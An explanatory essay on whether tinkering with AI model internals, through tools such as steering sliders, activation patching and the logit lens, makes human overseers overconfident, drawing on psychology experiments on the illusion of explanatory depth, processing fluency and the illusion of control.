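# Can hands-on tinkering with model internals produce unwarranted confidence?

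## What tinkering with a model's internals involves, and what it would mean to be overconfident

An AI model turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of calculations. Researchers have built tools that let a person tinker with a model, which here means reading its intermediate results, changing some of them by hand, and running the model again to see what happens. Some of the people who do this have to decide whether a model is fit to use, so it matters whether tinkering improves their understanding of the model or only makes them think it has.

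*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer working with an image classifier, a model that names what a photograph shows. The classifier had misidentified a photograph because it relied on a misleading word written across the image. A tool listed the internal components that had contributed most to the answer, and one of them responded to text. When the engineer turned that component off and ran the classifier again, it gave the right answer. The engineer called this "a proof for the hypothesis".

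It may well have been, for that photograph. The same engineer went on to worry about how the change would affect the model's other answers, so the remark hardly shows overconfidence. But it is natural to go from "I turned this down and the error went away" to "I know why this model fails," and much can go wrong in that inference.

### Activations and features

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them a little. An activation is one of these lists at a given layer. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each list holds 1,600 numbers. Image classifiers also compute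 activations, but they start from a picture instead of tokens.

Nobody can read 1,600 numbers and say what they mean. Reading them one at a time is of limited help, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or components in the activations that they can give a human-readable label. A direction specifies which numbers to raise and which to lower, in fixed proportions, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) introduces the idea with the standard example of arithmetic on words. Subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

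To find features in bulk, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The directions come without names. In the tool from the opening episode, software gathers the images that activate a component most strongly, averages the classifier's representations of them, and scores candidate words by how close they lie to that average. A label like "text" therefore summarizes a component's strongest examples and may not fit the weaker ones. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, add that one concept can split across several components as the set of directions grows, in which case turning down the one labeled "text" leaves some of the text-reading in place.

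Researchers don't even agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings: single neurons, directions, the elements that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the nodes of a circuit (a small sub-network that accounts for some behaviour). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the term broadly, as any internal representation that matches a human concept, but adds that if a feature really corresponds to a concept, raising or suppressing it should change the behaviour associated with that concept. A person moving a slider tests this on one input at a time.

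### Reading a layer as words, steering and patching

A language model ordinarily converts activations into words only at the end, when it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) applied the same conversion to earlier layers, a technique it named the logit lens. The result is a grid of words showing the model's provisional guess at each layer and position in the text. When GPT-2 was given a passage about GPT-3 that broke off at "an aut", its middle layers favoured "oreceptor", and later layers favoured the correct ending, "oregressive".

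The grid is so pleasant to read that it is easy to forget it is a translation. The original post cautioned that the lens shows only some of what is going on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that when a probe, a small classifier trained to detect information in a layer, finds that information, this doesn't show how the model uses it, or whether it does. The same is true of the lens, where a word that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by layer 20.

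To find out what a model uses, a person has to change something. Steering means raising or lowering a feature or direction in the activations to change the output. The image tool in the opening episode does this with a slider. If a component's original strength is *a* and the slider stands at *m*, somewhere between −1 and 1, the model runs with the strength

*a*′ = *a*(1 + *m*)

so that −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it alone and 1 doubles it. With language models, people more often add a direction to the activations while the model is writing. Researchers have found usable directions for sentiment and for refusing requests, among many others. Huang and colleagues caution that steering of this kind carries over unevenly to inputs unlike the ones it came from, and that it can disturb behaviour nobody meant to touch.

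Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. It needs two prompts that differ as little as possible. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". The person runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with the matching one from the Eiffel Tower run. With the right layer and position, the model now answers "Paris", so changing that one activation was enough to change the answer in that sentence. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information may be elsewhere, or the prompts may be a poor pair, and a beginner will have trouble telling which.

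### The tools and the people who use them

The best-known public site for this is Neuronpedia, an open-source website where visitors can browse the features of several dozen models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI, Meta and others, and steer many of them. Visitors can search more than 50 million of these components and vectors (Neuronpedia, 2026). The site also hosts the front end for circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic released publicly (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Circuit tracing draws a graph of at least some of the internal steps that led to an output, and users can then alter a feature in the graph and see how the output changes. SemanticLens, the image tool from the opening episode, also has a search box. In an example from *X-SYS* (2026), typing "pasta" brings up a component labelled "carbonara".

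Most of these interfaces are for specialists, and only three of the eleven that Huang and colleagues chart serve lay users. One of the three, TalkTuner, shows people what a chatbot has inferred about their demographics and lets them change those inferences. PatchLens, which is not on the chart, lets beginners use the logit lens and patching in a browser.

The people who matter most here are overseers, meaning anyone who must judge whether a model is safe or fit to use, such as an auditor, an evaluator, or the engineer who signs off a release. Overseers at the large AI companies already look inside their models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described trying sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing graphs as practical tools in its alignment assessment, the part of the testing that looks for bad intentions and bad habits.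 By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had a section on analyses of model internals, within its discussion of how far to rely on the alignment assessment. Such work is usually more systematic than one person adjusting a slider, but it means that beliefs people form by looking at and changing internals can influence release decisions.

### What a successful intervention entitles a person to say

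Once the classifier's answer has flipped, the engineer could say "it worked here", "this component causes the behaviour", or "I know where the model will fail". People slip from one claim to another in conversation, but the claims need quite different evidence.

"It worked here" needs nothing beyond the screen.

The claim "This component causes the behaviour" needs more evidence, because a single flipped answer could have other explanations. The classifier may have been so close to a tie that turning down any of a dozen components would have changed its answer. Turning this one down may have shifted others that depend on it. Or the label may describe only part of what the component responds to. To rule these out, the engineer would have to turn down other components of similar strength and see little change, then repeat the test on more photographs, with and without writing. Patching has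 the same limit. Lincroft and colleagues say that one patch supports a claim about one layer and position in one pair of prompts, and that researchers test many before concluding anything broader.

"I know where the model will fail" is a claim about photographs that nobody has tried yet. It is a claim about the model boundary, the line between inputs on which a model behaves as a person expects and inputs on which it doesn't. The idea comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which defines a model's "error boundary" as a function that assigns true or false to every input according to whether the model gets it right. The person working with the model has only a rough idea of that function, which can be wrong. "Model boundary" is a little broader than "error boundary", since an overseer may also care about refusals or flattery, which are awkward to describe as "right"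 or "wrong".

Bansal and colleagues watched people build such copies in a game. Players saw a series of objects with an AI adviser's verdict on each, and earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict but lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. For one player, the adviser was wrong only about small circles. After an early loss, the player learned to distrust small red circles, but then lost money several times on small blue ones. The player needed yet another loss, on a red one, to settle on the real rule, that the adviser was wrong about small circles of any colour. Most of the mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. The player had to learn a boundary with just two conditions, among objects with three visible properties, and was paid or fined after every decision, advantages that an overseer of a language model doesn't have.

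Someone can also know what caused an error without knowing the boundary between the inputs a model handles well and those it gets wrong. The text component may have caused the error, but the classifier may still handle most street signs and shop fronts correctly, and the slider experiment doesn't show which ones it will get wrong. People can also learn something useful about a boundary without seeing the internals. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments with 225 participants across three domains, in which people could read short notes on how the AI performed on particular kinds of input. The notes helped them correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. An overseer who mainly wants to know where a model fails might do as well with a good list of known failures as with a slider.

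### Confidence, understanding and trust

Whether a person is overconfident depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. Felt understanding is how well people believe they understand a model. Researchers measure it with ratings or by asking how sure people are, for example by asking the engineer, "Do you now understand this classifier?" Tested understanding is how well people predict or explain the model's behaviour on cases they have not seen. Researchers could measure it by giving the engineer fifty new photographs and asking which ones the classifier will get wrong.

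Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. An engineer who claims to be 90 per cent sure of each of fifty predictions, and gets thirty-five right, is overconfident by twenty percentage points.

Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster could say "30 per cent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the degree to which a person's confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong. Overseers need resolution because they cannot check everything and so focus on the cases where they feel unsure. If they feel equally sure everywhere, they will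 check the wrong cases.

Many studies of AI tools measure trust because it is easy to ask about, but a rise in trust is, by itself, poor evidence that tinkering has misled anyone. A person who trusts a model more after tinkering with it may be right to. Bansal and colleagues point out that people reject an AI's good advice as well as accept its bad advice, and someone who stops rejecting good advice will report more trust and make better decisions. Overconfidence can also take the form of distrust. The engineer, for example, might come away certain that the classifier fails on *every* picture with writing in it. Performance can also change when trust doesn't, as in the experiments with behaviour descriptions, where the notes had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

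### Two hypotheses

Acting on a system arguably teaches people more about what causes its behavior than watching it does. An observer can see that the text component was active when the classifier erred, but other components were active too, and watching alone won't show which of them caused the error. Turning one down can show whether it contributed. Acting can also reveal people's mistakes to them. Someone who expects the answer to change, and sees that it doesn't, learns that their understanding of the model is flawed, while someone who only reads explanations may never find out. Players in the adviser game moved closer to the best possible strategy over successive rounds, although they only accepted or overrode advice and never touched the adviser's internals. Huang and colleagues hope that well-designed access to internals will lead people to form and test hypotheses, and so bring their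 confidence into line with what they know.

The rival view is that acting on a model gives people a sense of mastery that exceeds their knowledge. They see at once that their action changed the answer, but not where else the change would hold. Lincroft and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of designing for beginners, because every technique supports only a limited conclusion and the output doesn't show the limits, which experts know from training and habit. The person moving the slider usually also chooses the photograph and the component, and decides when to stop. Anyone who keeps trying until the answer is right will therefore end on a success, whether or not they understand why. Huang and colleagues suggest that interfaces could present actions such as editing as deterministic, which might discourage users from treating the model as a person. Users who took that presentation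 literally might also assume that each control has one fixed effect.

The two views make different, testable predictions. If tinkering teaches people about a model, those who tinker should predict its behaviour on new inputs better than those who only watched, and their confidence should rise no faster than their accuracy. If tinkering mainly makes people feel that they understand the model, their confidence should rise while their accuracy stays flat or rises more slowly. No experiment yet seems to have tested these predictions against each other on professional overseers; the nearest evidence comes from students, online workers and small groups of engineers. A mixed result is also quite possible, and may be the most awkward one for an overseer. Tinkering could teach people something true about a component and also persuade them that they know its limits when they don't. The engineer would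 then be right about the photograph on the screen and the text component, but still have no idea how the classifier will respond to a road sign.

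## Zips, toilets and locks: the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, published *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, a paper of twelve studies that named the illusion of explanatory depth. People under this illusion believe they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until they try to explain it. If people overestimate their understanding of household objects, they might do the same with a model whose labelled components they can see on a screen. The strength of that argument depends on what the experiments measured, which was mostly how well people felt they understood things.

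### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale by showing them a shallow account of how a crossbow works as an example of 1, a partial account as a 4 and an expert's as a 7. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener, a zip and a cylinder lock. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each of four items works, and rated their understanding again.

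Later researchers often stop there, but *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that participants in the original procedure also had to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, used the same sequence with 83 undergraduates at Binghamton University. For a manual air pump, they asked how pulling the handle gets air into the chamber. The students rated themselves after that question and twice more after the expert's explanation, once for how much they had known beforehand and once for how much they knew now. Each person therefore rates a device five times, and the illusion is the fall from the first rating to a later one, usually the second or third.

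Ratings did fall. One of the original experiments had only sixteen students, but other researchers have since found the same drop many times. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

The fall isn't large, at least in recent online samples. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) recruited 240 people online, and their average rating for the device they explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60. The average participant started in the middle of the scale, so wasn't claiming to be an expert.

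These results are all self-ratings, and the second rating could be as wrong as the first. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson directly tested what people know about bicycles. In one task, participants had to pick the picture with the chain in the right place. The wrong options included a chain looped around the pedals and the front wheel, which would make steering difficult. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that over a quarter of participants chose wrongly in one of Lawson's studies, and 43 per cent in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes. Almost all of a bicycle's parts are visible, and people still made these errors, so the illusion can't just be people becoming more modest when asked to write an explanation.

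### Knowing how to work it and knowing how it works

Rozenblit and Keil ran the same kind of test on other knowledge, including national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, to see whether people overrate all their knowledge or mainly their knowledge of mechanisms. People overestimated their knowledge of facts and stories much less than their knowledge of mechanisms, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz describe the overestimate as absent for procedures. Experiments on power by Körner and colleagues also suggest that the illusion is separate from ordinary overconfidence, because making people feel powerful made them more overconfident in general but hardly changed the illusion. This is somewhat relevant to overseers, who may have the power to stop a release.

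The result for procedures matters for tinkering because tinkering involves both kinds of knowledge. An engineer who has used a slider for an hour knows how to turn a component down, and probably judges that ability quite accurately. The engineer's confidence is misplaced if they also take it as a sign that they know why turning the component down changed the output. The two are easy to confuse in English because "How does this work?" can be a request for either kind of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks this while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and who wants to know which button to press rather than how short-range radio waves work.

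Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that this confusion produced much of the illusion. The original prompt asked people how well they felt they understood each item, and a person could reasonably take that to mean knowing what it is for and how to use it. They gave some students that prompt and asked others to rate how deeply they understood the physical workings. Ratings fell less in the second group, and the difference between the groups was about 0.6 of a standard deviation. In the second group, the illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zip. The combined analysis of both devices appears to count each student twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is, but the effect also shows up for each device alone.

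The figures from Meyers and colleagues suggest the same thing. Their second experiment used the same six devices as the first, but specified that "understanding" meant being able to state how each step causes the next. People's first ratings averaged about 3.5, compared with 3.99 in the first experiment. The comparison is only suggestive because the participants were different. Still, some of the apparent illusion probably comes from people generously answering a vague question, and a researcher's question to an engineer, "Do you now understand this classifier?", is very vague.

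### Parts on display

Rozenblit and Keil also asked why mechanisms in particular should mislead people. Their main answer was that visible parts let people work out an explanation on the spot, and the illusion was most robust where they could do this. Someone holding a can opener can look from the handle to the gear to the cutting wheel and explain decently how it works. They then credit themselves with knowing this, although much of the explanation came from looking at the can opener and would be far less detailed without it.

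Another cause is that explanations have no obvious end. Someone asked for the capital of Peru finds out at once whether they can name it. But "the key turns it" and "the key lifts some pins out of the way" both count as explanations of a lock, and neither makes it obvious that there is more to know. People also seldom have to explain how a lock works, so they have few chances to discover that they can't.

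None of these experiments involved an AI model, so applying them to a tool that displays a model's components is an inference. Rozenblit and Keil also didn't compare people who had handled a lock with people who had only looked at one, so they give no direct evidence that handling things adds to the illusion. But the conditions they describe are close to what an interface like SemanticLens provides. The engineer sees a short list of parts with names like "text" and can make up a story at once: the classifier detected the writing, the writing led it to the wrong object, and without the writing it would have been right. Nothing marks the point where that story is complete, either. It leaves out how the component came to respond to text, which later layers use it, and what else they combine it with. An engineer can miss these gaps, just as most people don't notice that they have left the pins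 out of their explanation of a lock.

A model component's label may fit only the examples that activate it most strongly, so a person can give a fluent explanation of a model using parts that don't exist as described. A bicycle doesn't pose this problem, because parts like the chain are really there.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker illusion. People have used zips since childhood, but a model component labelled "carbonara" is unfamiliar to most of them, which may keep them wary. Users who predict a slider's effect before moving it can also find out that they were wrong. And the engineer can leave the tool open, since mistaking what is on the screen for what is in one's head does no harm while the screen is still there. Leaving it open helps with the photograph being examined, but not with the model boundary. On balance, the comparison with household devices seems close enough to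 give reason to expect the illusion, but much too loose to estimate its size.

### Explaining a zip and doubting a helicopter

The usual account of the illusion is that explaining how a zip works exposes a gap in what a person knows about zips. Meyers and colleagues call this the specificity principle, and noticed that hardly anyone had tested it. In the standard task, people re-rate only the item they have explained. If their ratings of everything else also fell, the drop would not be evidence of a gap specific to zips.

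So they had each participant rate six items, explain one, and rate all six again. In the second and third experiments they added a group who, instead of explaining an item, copied out a description of a bedroom, a dull task of about the same length. The items in the third experiment included devices, natural phenomena, such as how snow forms, and political and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

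| Experiment | What people rated | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The other five items | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The other five items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | The other five items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
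| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People's ratings of their own understanding fell at least as far for the items they had not explained as for the one they had. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining one item teaches people more about the others than about that item, because the pattern varies from item to item. Ratings for the quartz watch, for instance, didn't change after people explained the zip.

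In the second experiment, people in the copying group, who explained nothing, still lowered their ratings by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, about half the 0.36-point fall for the explained item. In the third, the copying group lowered their ratings by 0.15, against 0.21 for the explained item. The differences, 0.17 and 0.06 points, estimate how much explaining something lowers people's ratings of their understanding of that particular thing. These estimates may be slightly off, because more people seem to have dropped out when they had to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have been more reflective.

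Ratings can fall even when nothing has happened between them, because people tend to give higher answers the first time they answer a question about themselves. They may also take a second request as a hint that their first answer was too high, or think harder about it. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, mentions another possible cause, regression to the mean, in which people who gave an extreme rating by chance drift back towards the average. That can account for some individual changes, but it should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it doesn't easily explain a fall in a whole group's average.

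Wilson also objects that Meyers and colleagues collected all the second ratings on one page, which encourages people to compare items instead of judging each one separately. In Wilson's own experiment, people explained six devices and rated twelve. Wilson expected ratings to fall less for the unexplained devices, but they fell more. Some of the drop remained a week later, even for devices that participants were seeing for the first time. An earlier dissertation by Roeder had found a smaller fall for unexplained items than for explained ones, so the relative sizes are unsettled. But all three studies found that explaining some items also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of items they hadn't explained.

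People may still discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain a zip. Someone might get stuck on the zip and sensibly conclude that they would get stuck on the piano key too. But a researcher who sees only the lower rating can't tell that person from one who has simply become humbler about everything. Likewise, if an engineer rates their understanding of a classifier lower after trying to explain it, the lower rating doesn't show that they found a gap in their knowledge of it.

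The experiment by Silk-Eglit and Kurtz shows how the method can mislead. Before explaining a device, some students had to list similar devices and work out how they differed from it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz hoped this would lead to better explanations and so to a smaller drop in the students' ratings of their own understanding. Instead the drop grew, and they reported a larger illusion. But the students had given their first rating before this exercise, so it can't have inflated what they originally believed. Unless the groups differed by chance from the start, the exercise must have lowered the later ratings. The larger "illusion" then means that the students ended up more modest, which shouldn't count against them.

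### Searching the web and asking a chatbot

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on how looking things up online affects people's opinion of their own knowledge. People who had searched for explanations rated themselves better able to answer questions on *unrelated* subjects than people who had not searched. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. Together with the results from Meyers and colleagues, this suggests that a person's rating of one item depends a good deal on their general sense of how much they know, which searching seems to raise and explaining seems to lower.

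People may feel they understand something better even without searching for an explanation. Wilson describes a study by Sloman and Rabb (2016) in which participants rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to get. An overseer using a public library of labelled features is in a similar position, since a person or some software has apparently already worked out what each feature means. The overseer's confidence may rise for the same reason. That is a guess, but it would be easy to test by showing overseers the same features with and without labels.

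*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, comes closest to isolating the effect of doing something to get an explanation. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third got no material. The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. This group's explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who had only read the texts, according to both independent coders and text-based measures.

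This is a good design because the first two groups got the same text and differed only in how it reached them. It also checks the quality of the explanations, which the rating method alone does not. But the result is more ambiguous than the title suggests. The gap between prediction and self-rating can widen because the prediction was too high or because the self-rating was low, and the chatbot group had reason to rate itself low, since its explanations were worse. Perhaps asking the chatbot made students feel they knew more than they did, or perhaps it only distracted them from the text and they then correctly marked themselves down. Either would count against the chatbot as a way to learn, but only the first is the illusion of explanatory depth. Typing a question is also very different from changing a model's activations and watching what happens, which gives a person new evidence rather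 than another way to get the same text.

### What a rating can tell anyone about an overseer

Chromik and colleagues (2021) have since applied the rate-and-explain method to explanations of AI predictions, and researchers could easily apply it to tinkering too. Suppose the engineer with the image classifier turns down the text component, rates their understanding of the classifier at 5, tries to write out how it gets from a photograph to an answer, and then lowers the rating to 4. The researcher has learned that the engineer's felt understanding is easily shaken. This is useful to know, because an overseer whose confidence drops after ten minutes of writing should probably do the writing before signing anything. Experienced overseers may need the exercise too, since researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices.

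But the researcher hasn't learned whether tinkering caused the original 5. To find out, they would need a rating from the engineer before the engineer touched the slider, and two ratings from another group that never touched it, because the copying group in Meyers's experiments shows that ratings can change on their own. The method also doesn't show whether 5 was too high or 4 is about right, because nobody can say what share of predictions a person at 5 should get right. Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, noted that earlier work on the illusion had focused mainly on feelings of understanding, a limitation built into the task.

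The method also tests the wrong kind of knowledge for some of an overseer's purposes. A cyclist may draw the chain in the wrong place and still know that the bicycle will slide on wet leaves. An engineer might likewise fail to explain how the classifier works and still predict which photographs it will misclassify. Lawson's bicycle test is a better model here than the seven-point scale because its questions have right answers, as would a test on new photographs.

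Asking overseers to write explanations might still be an easy way to reduce their confidence. If they are generally overconfident, that would improve their calibration, but it would do much less for resolution. This is because the doubt that explaining produces seems to spread to things people haven't tried to explain, and there is little sign that it is greatest for the things they understand worst. An engineer who becomes equally less sure about every photograph will still send the same ones for checking.

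## Ease, watching and control: experiments on why acting on a system can feel like knowing it

People's ratings of their own understanding can change a good deal while their understanding stays the same, so the ratings must depend on something besides knowledge. Two likely influences are how easy the material feels and how much control the person seems to have. A slider that instantly changes a model's answer makes the work feel easy and gives the user a strong sense of control. But acting on a system is also one of the best ways to learn how it works, and people in experiments on causal learning do learn this way.

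### When easy material feels learned

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. People can't directly observe how much they have stored in memory, so they judge partly by ease, which is usually a reasonable sign. Ease misleads them when it comes from something else, such as a speaker's polish. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or a halting one who mumbled and avoided eye contact. Students who saw the halting lecturer expected to remember less than those who saw the fluent one, but they remembered just as much.

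In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that ease affects judgment in much the same way whatever its source. Wänke and Undorf dispute this in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency* (2024). They report that people's judgments of truth depended more on how easily they grasped an idea than on how easily they could see or read it, while the reverse was true for judgments of beauty. If they are right, the label beside a slider may mislead an engineer more than the slider's smooth movement does, because a word like "text" makes the result easy to explain.

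Confidence that comes from ease can go along with better performance. In an experiment with 1,019 people, Fort and Shulman found that people given an easier task reported more ease, those who reported more ease felt more capable, and those who felt more capable were better at detecting misinformation. The experimenters varied only the difficulty of the task, though, so people who were already good at spotting misinformation may have felt capable for that reason.

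### A harder class that taught more

Deslauriers and colleagues compared the feeling of learning with actual learning among 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week they split the students at random between two rooms. In one room the instructor lectured and solved sample problems while the students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. At the next class the groups swapped methods. Everyone got the same slides and handouts. After each class the students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a twelve-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

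After the active class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, roughly enough to move an average student above two-thirds of the lecture group, but they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In later interviews, 15 of 17 students found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture.

Deslauriers and colleagues think ease explains much of this. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for those ratings, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. "Effective" is a loose measure of ease, although students said in interviews that they mostly took it to mean clarity, organisation and flow. Students may also have called an instructor effective because they felt they had learned a lot.

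In *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, Serra questions whether laboratory effects of this kind matter in everyday learning. The physics result suggests that they sometimes do, since these were real courses and the gap was large. The result is also somewhat reassuring about experts, because the feeling of having learned matched the test score more closely among students who knew more physics to begin with.

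This experiment gives little support to the idea that hands-on work by itself inflates confidence, because here it lowered confidence. The physics students were struggling with problems they didn't know how to solve, and they could tell. Moving a slider is also active, but it takes almost no effort. The experiment didn't test that combination of activity and ease, which is the one that matters for tinkering.

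### Watching an expert twenty times

Watching someone else do something difficult can make people more confident that they could do it, even if doing it themselves makes them modest. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) showed people a short video of a skilled performer either once or twenty times. In three experiments, they compared participants' predicted performance with their actual performance.

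| Task and scale | Viewings | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 1 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 20 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 20 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze on screen (0 to 100% match) | 1 | 56.4 | 48.1 |
| Tracing a maze on screen (0 to 100% match) | 20 | 67.8 | 49.2 |

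Twenty viewings raised people's predictions in all three tasks but made no reliable difference to performance. For darts, some people made the predictions and others threw, while for the other two tasks the same people did both.

In another experiment, people watched a man whip a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Twenty viewings raised their confidence that they could do it, but a minute with written instructions did not. When Kardas and O'Brien cropped the video to show the dishes but not the man's movements, twenty viewings left people feeling they had learned little more than one viewing did. People seem to feel they have learned the steps only when they can follow them. A tool that displays a model's components and what each one contributed makes the steps very easy to follow.

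In the last experiment, museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins twenty times and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling, and their ratings fell from 3.06 to 2.23 on a seven-point scale. Others spent the minute writing out how the juggler did it, and their ratings barely changed (2.74 to 2.69). Explaining did lower people's ratings in the experiments on zips and locks, where they had to explain a mechanism. The museum visitors were describing a sequence of movements they had just seen, which is closer to a procedure, and people don't seem to overrate their knowledge of procedures much.

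These findings concern skill, and someone can understand juggling without being able to juggle. Still, watching made people overconfident and holding the pins corrected them, so a person who only watches a recording of someone else tinkering might also become overconfident. It is less clear that moving a slider would correct anyone. The pins weighed three and a half pounds each, so holding them for a minute revealed part of what makes juggling hard. A slider feels the same to move whether the component behind it is simple or tangled up with others.

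### Does making things harder help?

If ease misleads people, making a task harder might help. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments in which small difficulties, such as a degraded font or furrowing their brows while reading, seemed to make people reason more carefully. With the degraded font, people also did better on syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. A designer who believed this result might give overseers a deliberately awkward tool.

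It probably wouldn't work. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled one of the original font experiments, which used maths problems with tempting wrong answers, with sixteen attempts to repeat it. They found no effect on how many problems people solved, even when they looked for it under specific conditions such as high cognitive ability. In a later meta-analysis, Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) found that hard-to-read text didn't help people remember or apply what they read, but it lowered their estimates of how much they had learned.

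The physics students learned from the difficulty of the physics itself, whereas small print only makes a problem harder to read. Similarly, an awkward slider would make overseers less confident without making them better at predicting the model.

### Lottery tickets, sliders and the feeling of control

The best-known evidence that control misleads people comes from Ellen Langer's 1975 paper on what Langer called the illusion of control. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe its most famous experiment. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets picturing football players. Twenty-seven people chose their ticket, and twenty-six others received one matched to a ticket someone else had chosen. Langer then asked each person what they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others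 wanted $1.96. In another Langer experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned them all at once. When offered a ticket in a lottery with better odds, 64 per cent of the first group kept their old ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the second.

However, a selling price can reflect more than a person's estimate of the odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people who chose a ticket may have liked the player on it, or dreaded selling it and then seeing it win. A 1995 paper by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, quoted in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), reports four experiments that tried and failed to replicate this kind of finding.

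Klusowski and colleagues then ran seventeen preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In one, people picked three numbers from one to six or had a computer pick for them, and rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. When people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a single number, both groups bet 21 cents. In later experiments some people rated their chosen box as more likely to hold a prize, but they had believed this before choosing it and picked it for that reason.

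Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. They told everyone that one of three boxes held a dollar and that each box was equally likely to hold it. Still, 22.0 per cent of the people who had chosen a box gave the boxes unequal odds, as did 22.2 per cent of those given a box at random and 20.7 per cent of those who gave their odds before anyone picked a box.

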